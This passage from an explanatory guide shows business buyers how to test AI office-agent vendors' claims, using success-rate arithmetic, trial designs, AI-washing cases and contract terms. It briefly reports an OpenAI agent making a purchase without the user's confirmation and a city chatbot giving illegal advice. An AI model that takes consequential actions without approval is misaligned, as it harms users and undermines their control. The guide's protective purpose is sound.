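The buyer should also ask who decided whether the agent had succeeded. If the vendor counted every request that drew no complaint as a success, a wrong address that nobody noticed for a month would count too. If a language model judged the work, the buyer should ask how often people checked its verdicts, since the AI judge in OpenAgentSafety found only half as many unsafe runs as the experts did.

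A vendor can inflate its agent's success rate without being dishonest, by adjusting the agent until it handles the same 1,000 test requests well. The agent may do worse on other requests, so a buyer can test it on 50 of its own, including a few that the agent should refuse or ask about.

The vendor may have measured the 95% accuracy under different settings from those that let the agent work "fully autonomously." According to Staufer and colleagues, actions in HubSpot's Breeze require approval by default when a user sets up an agent, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. The vendor of a similar product could measure accuracy with approvals on and advertise the autonomy the agent has with them off. The buyer needs accuracy and autonomy measured in the same runs.

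Finally, the vendor hasn't mentioned what the other 5% cost. If a success saves the company an amount v, a failure costs it c, and the success rate is s, the agent does more good than harm when

s × v > (1 − s) × c

At a 95% success rate, an agent saves time overall if an average failure wastes less than 19 times as much time as a success saves. If each completed request saves four minutes, that limit is 76 minutes, leaving aside the price of the product and the time people spend supervising it. Sorting out a double-booked meeting takes less than that, but recovering money sent to the wrong bank account usually takes more.

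### Most of the code, and most of the changes

Two accurate figures about the same work can give opposite impressions. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Suppose engineers make 100 changes of 100 lines each. In 88 of them, AI writes 85 lines and a person writes 15. In the other 12, AI writes every line. AI has then written 87% of the lines (8,680 of 10,000), but people still had to take part in 88% of the changes.

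The story is based on Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated, but that humans remain involved and the work as a whole hasn't sped up significantly. Google deserves credit for publishing both figures, but a company writing a safety report has reason to play down how fast its AI is improving itself.

An office agent could write 90% of the words in a company's emails while a person still had to correct or redirect most of the emails. A vendor would probably advertise the share of words the agent writes, but the number of employees the company needs depends on the share of emails that need a person's help.

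### A weak function behind a good average

Suppose customers in the vendor's trial used only two of the agent's ten functions. Scheduling made up 90% of requests and succeeded 99% of the time, while payments made up the other 10% and succeeded 59% of the time. The overall rate is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%

The overall success rate would also be 95% if customers used all ten functions equally and nine succeeded 99% of the time, but payments only 59%. In both cases, the vendor can truthfully advertise 95% even though the agent gets about two in five payments wrong.

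Out of 10,000 requests in the first case, 90 scheduling requests and 410 payments fail, so payments account for 10% of the requests and 82% of the failures. Failed payments also do the most harm. At a 59% success rate, the payment function does more harm than good if the average failure does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a success does good. If a successful payment saves four minutes, the function becomes a net loss when the average failure wastes six.

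The average also changes with the buyer's mix of work. A company where payments make up 30% of requests would see an average of 87% from the same agent, even if the agent performed each function as well as it did in the trial.

A buyer should ask for the agent's success rate in each function and the number of attempts behind it. If the agent succeeded in 59 of 100 payments, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 68%. If it succeeded in 6 of 10, the range would be 31% to 83%, which is too wide to be useful.

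### How many runs would prove it?

A buyer needs far fewer test runs to expose an unreliable function than to show that one is reliable. An agent that succeeds at 59% of payments has only a 0.5% chance of getting ten in a row right, so ten test payments, which a buyer could run in a morning, would almost certainly reveal the problem.

If a function fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the buyer needs so many clean runs that an agent failing at rate p would manage them only 5% of the time:

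(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The 3/n rule for relaxing approvals comes from this approximation. For a 1% limit, the runs add up as follows.

| Tested to a 1% limit | Clean runs |
|---|---|
| One function | 300 |
| Ten functions | 3,000 |
| The 45 pairs of those functions | 13,500 |
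| Functions and pairs together | 16,500 |

If a person needs ten minutes to check each run, 16,500 runs take 2,750 hours, well over a year's work. Testing the 120 sets of three would add 36,000 runs. The 95% confidence applies to each function separately. To be 95% confident about all ten at once, the buyer would need about 530 clean runs of each instead of 300.

Good agents would often fail such a test. An agent that fails one run in a thousand has only a 5% chance of completing the 3,000 runs for its ten functions without a failure. If one run of a function fails, the buyer can continue the trial, but needs about 475 runs of that function in total to support the same 1% limit.

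The runs also have to differ from one another. Running 30 tasks ten times each measures consistency, but it isn't the same as 300 independent runs. If the agent always gets the same result on a given task, the buyer has in effect tested 30 cases, and 30 cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 10%.

The same arithmetic applies in other industries, which have much stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this target through flying alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. Aviation engineers also model how a system can fail, so they don't have to rely only on counting failures.

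These numbers limit the vendor too. It can collect many more runs than a buyer can, but it can't foresee every job and setting in which customers will use an open-ended product. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed business agent as the joint product of the platform and its customer. The customer can't inspect the model, and neither side fully sees what the other has contributed. A vendor may therefore refuse to promise a success rate for a particular office because it honestly doesn't know what the rate would be.

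### What a buyer can do instead

A buyer can start by deciding how many failures it could tolerate. Suppose it changes 2,000 meetings a month and could accept 100 mistakes, a rate of 5%. By the 3/n rule, 60 clean runs are enough to show that the agent meets this limit. If the buyer also makes 200 payments a month and would accept one serious mistake a year, or one in 2,400 payments, it would need 7,200 clean runs.

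A short trial can settle the question about meetings, but few companies would run 7,200 test payments. For payments, the buyer should test enough to find the common faults and then limit the damage from the rest. It could allow payments only to known suppliers and cap each payment at $500. Each mistake would then cost much less, so the buyer could tolerate more of them and would need less evidence before it starts using the agent.

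The next step is to run the agent alongside staff. The agent receives the same requests as the employees and prepares answers but has no permission to carry them out, while the employees do the work as usual. Someone who doesn't know which answers came from the agent then compares the two answers to each request.

Suppose this goes on for a month and covers 400 requests. The agent and the staff give the same answer to 352 of them. The reviewer finds that, of the other 48, the agent was wrong in 30, the staff were wrong in 12, and both answers were acceptable in 6. The agent's known error rate is therefore 7.5%, and the staff's is 3%. The staff's rate is useful because few companies know how often their employees make mistakes, and without it a buyer might hold the agent to a standard that the staff don't meet.

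Parallel running misses any error that the agent and the employee both make. If the customer record contains the wrong address, both will probably use it, so the reviewer should also check a sample of the matching answers. Parallel running is also a poor test of long tasks, because the agent never sees the results of its own actions, and it can't detect lost updates, because the agent saves nothing. A test copy of the systems is better for finding those problems.

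The agent's first real jobs should be ones that people can undo, such as drafting replies, labelling files and moving internal meetings. The buyer should try undoing them before the agent starts. The founder of PocketOS discovered the problem with his backups only after the deletion. Restoring one deleted file and one old customer record as a test would take less than an hour.

### When people did the work

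In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors. When a customer clicked "buy" on a pair of sneakers, the app's AI was supposed to choose the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the order. Saniger told investors that Nate could do this "without human intervention", except in certain edge cases, and raised more than $40 million.

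The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* gives a very different account. It alleges that Saniger bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but that it could never consistently complete purchases. It also alleges that the app's real automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand. The SEC filed a parallel civil case, and its *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* alleges that Nate also completed a smaller share of transactions than Saniger had told investors. The Justice Department's announcement stresses that the charges are only accusations.

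According to the allegations, Nate had a dashboard that showed its automation rate, but Saniger restricted access to it and told employees to keep the rate secret. He allegedly gave trade secrecy as one reason. Vendors do have real secrets, but an honest vendor can usually let an outside auditor see the records under a confidentiality agreement. A buyer who asks for logs and gets only assurances should treat the claim as unproven.

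A news search would also have helped. In 2022, three years before the charges, the technology news outlet The Information had reported on Nate's use of human labour (Fortune, 2025).

The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) describes the two Nate cases as the first "AI washing" cases that these agencies brought under the Trump administration. The term, which Mondaq traces to "greenwashing", means making unfounded claims about an AI product. In 2025 the research firm Gartner used a narrower term, "agent washing", for relabelling chatbots and older automation as agents when they had gained little ability to act. A buyer can check for this by giving the product a goal that it can reach in several ways and removing the most obvious one. A product that only follows a fixed script will probably stop.

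The Nate cases concern investors, but American regulators have also acted on behalf of customers. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Air AI. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service representatives and, together with its other services, make business owners large sums of money. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, takes the case as a sign that regulators now scrutinize claims about agents and productivity under consumer protection law.

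Most of the charges concerned promised earnings and refunds, so the case shows less about how well the software worked, though the complaint also alleged that Air AI misrepresented the performance of its services. The company settled, and its owners are banned from selling business opportunities.

AI Law Wiki's *News FTC Air AI Settlement 2026* dates the settlement to March 24, 2026, and estimates that Air AI had collected about $19 million from customers. The FTC obtained an $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because the defendants couldn't pay, leaving $50,000 for the customers, or about a quarter of a cent for every dollar they had spent. Buyers can't count on a regulator to get their money back, so they have to check the vendor's claims before they pay.

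### Claims that hold up

Outsiders have also confirmed that products are as good as their makers suggest. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports that Google's new model scored 53 on the company's index. This was level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash line. A vendor could have cited this result as good evidence that Gemini 4 Argon was one of the strongest models available in September.

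The same page shows that a true claim about price can soon become outdated. Gemini 4 Argon cost $1.99 per task, about 60% as much as GPT-6 Astra, but only because Google was offering a 50% discount. At the standard price of $3.98, it would cost about 20% more than GPT-6 Astra. It also produced more than twice as much text per task, so a buyer who compared only the price per token would have underestimated the bill.

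However, Artificial Analysis tested a model, while a company buys an agent with tools, permissions and a harness, so tests of the whole product are more useful. The Remote Labor Index included one agent as sold, Manus, but nobody seems to have published an independent trial of a broad office agent across all the functions its vendor advertises.

Incidents in use can show that a safeguard sometimes fails. According to Passi and Singh, when OpenAI announced an agent mode for its chatbot in 2025, it assured users that "ChatGPT requests permission before taking actions of consequence". Rabanser and colleagues report that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, had made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They also mention a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, and write that in both cases the developers had judged the system capable in internal assessments. Two incidents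 are too few to show how often such failures happen, but they are a good reason to test the permission prompts during a trial.

A vendor can make its claims more credible by publishing failures alongside successes. Google DeepMind did this with Aletheia, a research assistant for mathematics. Aletheia's showcase results included a paper written entirely by the AI, but The Decoder reports that Google also tested the system on 700 open problems and that it got most of them wrong. Mathematical AI is much better now, so that result is out of date, but the practice is still a good model. Vendors of office agents could publish the number of requests attempted beside each success story.

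### What vendors disclose

The AI Agent Index is the most complete survey of what vendors publish. For each of its 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues looked for information on eight aspects of safety, such as internal testing, outside testing and known incidents. They found nothing in 135 of the 240 cases.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 42 of 96 (44%) |
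| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business agents | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Business agents, which are most like the office agent, had the largest share of gaps. Of all 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Nine had published scores on ability benchmarks, often without any safety results.

Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a public report on tests and risks) for the agent itself rather than for the underlying model. Dangerous behaviour can also come from the tools, memory and planning that the vendor has added, so a vendor that answers a safety question with only the model's test results has covered just one component of the agent.

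Vendors of business agents tend to offer certificates of compliance. These cover matters a buyer needs to know about, such as data security, but they don't show whether the agent pays the right invoice. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its AI product, Breeze, but published neither the method nor the results.

Four agents that can act on their own, including Breeze, had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once but not individual ones. Twelve of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. A buyer can check the stop control and the monitoring during a trial by stopping one of two running tasks, then asking for the record of each.

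Other vendors disclose much more. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight aspects of safety, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft generally gave the fullest reports. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information on only one aspect.

A missing entry doesn't prove that the vendor did no testing. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with the vendors, and didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies replied with substantive comments. The index also stops at the end of 2025, so some vendors may have published more since. A buyer who is about to sign may well get answers from vendors that didn't reply to the researchers.

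### What a contract can require

Passi and Singh recommend that deployers insist on independent review, access to the records of any incident, and clear procedures for reporting failures. Each requirement has to be specific to be useful.

A contract that gives the buyer a right to "logs" could mean only a list of finished tasks. To trace a wrong payment, the buyer needs a record of every tool call, the data each call returned, the version of the model, and the name of anyone who approved the step. The contract should also set how long the vendor keeps these records and let the buyer export them, because an error in a customer record may go unnoticed for months.

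An obligation to report incidents usually needs a deadline and a clear starting point for it. If a vendor must report a problem within 72 hours of learning about it, a vendor that monitors badly can report months after the problem occurs and still comply. OpenAI learned of several of its June incidents only in August or September. The buyer should therefore ask what the vendor monitors, and should require it to report faults found at other customers that could also affect the buyer's agent.

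A buyer needs to know when the model changes because earlier test results may not hold for the new one. Breeze selects its model automatically, so a customer might not notice a change. A contract could require a month's notice and access to the old version while the buyer retests. But a vendor that builds on another company's model may be able to promise only to pass on whatever notice it receives.

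The contract can also turn the advertised rate into an obligation. Instead of "95% of requests", it could require that 95% of payments be correct without human help. The buyer would check a random sample of 200 payments each month, and the vendor would owe a refund if fewer than 95% were correct. The refund helps only if the vendor can pay it, and a vendor may also refuse. The FTC alleged that Air AI had refused refunds to customers who met its conditions.

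Small companies may have to accept a vendor's standard terms, but they can compare different vendors' terms before choosing. An agent with exportable logs and a fixed model version may be a better purchase than one with a slightly higher success rate. Buyers should also check which duties the terms pass on to them. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

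### From a demonstration to an audited record

A demonstration is the weakest evidence a vendor can offer. Passi and Singh observe that companies build and market agents to work seamlessly, which makes failures harder to notice. A buyer can learn more by asking the presenter to interrupt the agent halfway through a task, explain what it has done so far, and undo that work.

The checklist below runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

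| Evidence | What it can show | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The agent can do the task at least once | How many attempts did it take? Can we choose the task? |
| Vendor's own test | A success rate on the vendor's tasks | What is the rate for each function? Who judged, and how often did people help? |
| Independent test of the model | How the model compares with others | Does the product use this model with the same settings? |
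| Independent test of the product | How the agent performs as sold | Who paid for the test? Did it include our functions and any pairs of them? |
| The buyer's own trial | How the agent performs on the buyer's work | How many different cases did we try? Did we check the records ourselves? |
| Audited field record | How often the agent fails in real use, and at what cost | Did the auditor see every run? Which version and permissions does the record cover? |

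It matters who paid for an audit, just as it does with vendor-funded surveys. An audited record from a company whose work is very different from the buyer's may be less useful than the buyer's own trial.

A new product has no field record, so a buyer who always required one would never try anything new. How much evidence a buyer needs depends on how much damage the agent could do. The company might let the agent draft replies based on the vendor's own test, and let it move internal meetings after a month of running it alongside the existing process. The company could keep approving payments to new bank accounts itself until other companies' audited records, covering thousands of such payments, show how often the agent gets them wrong.
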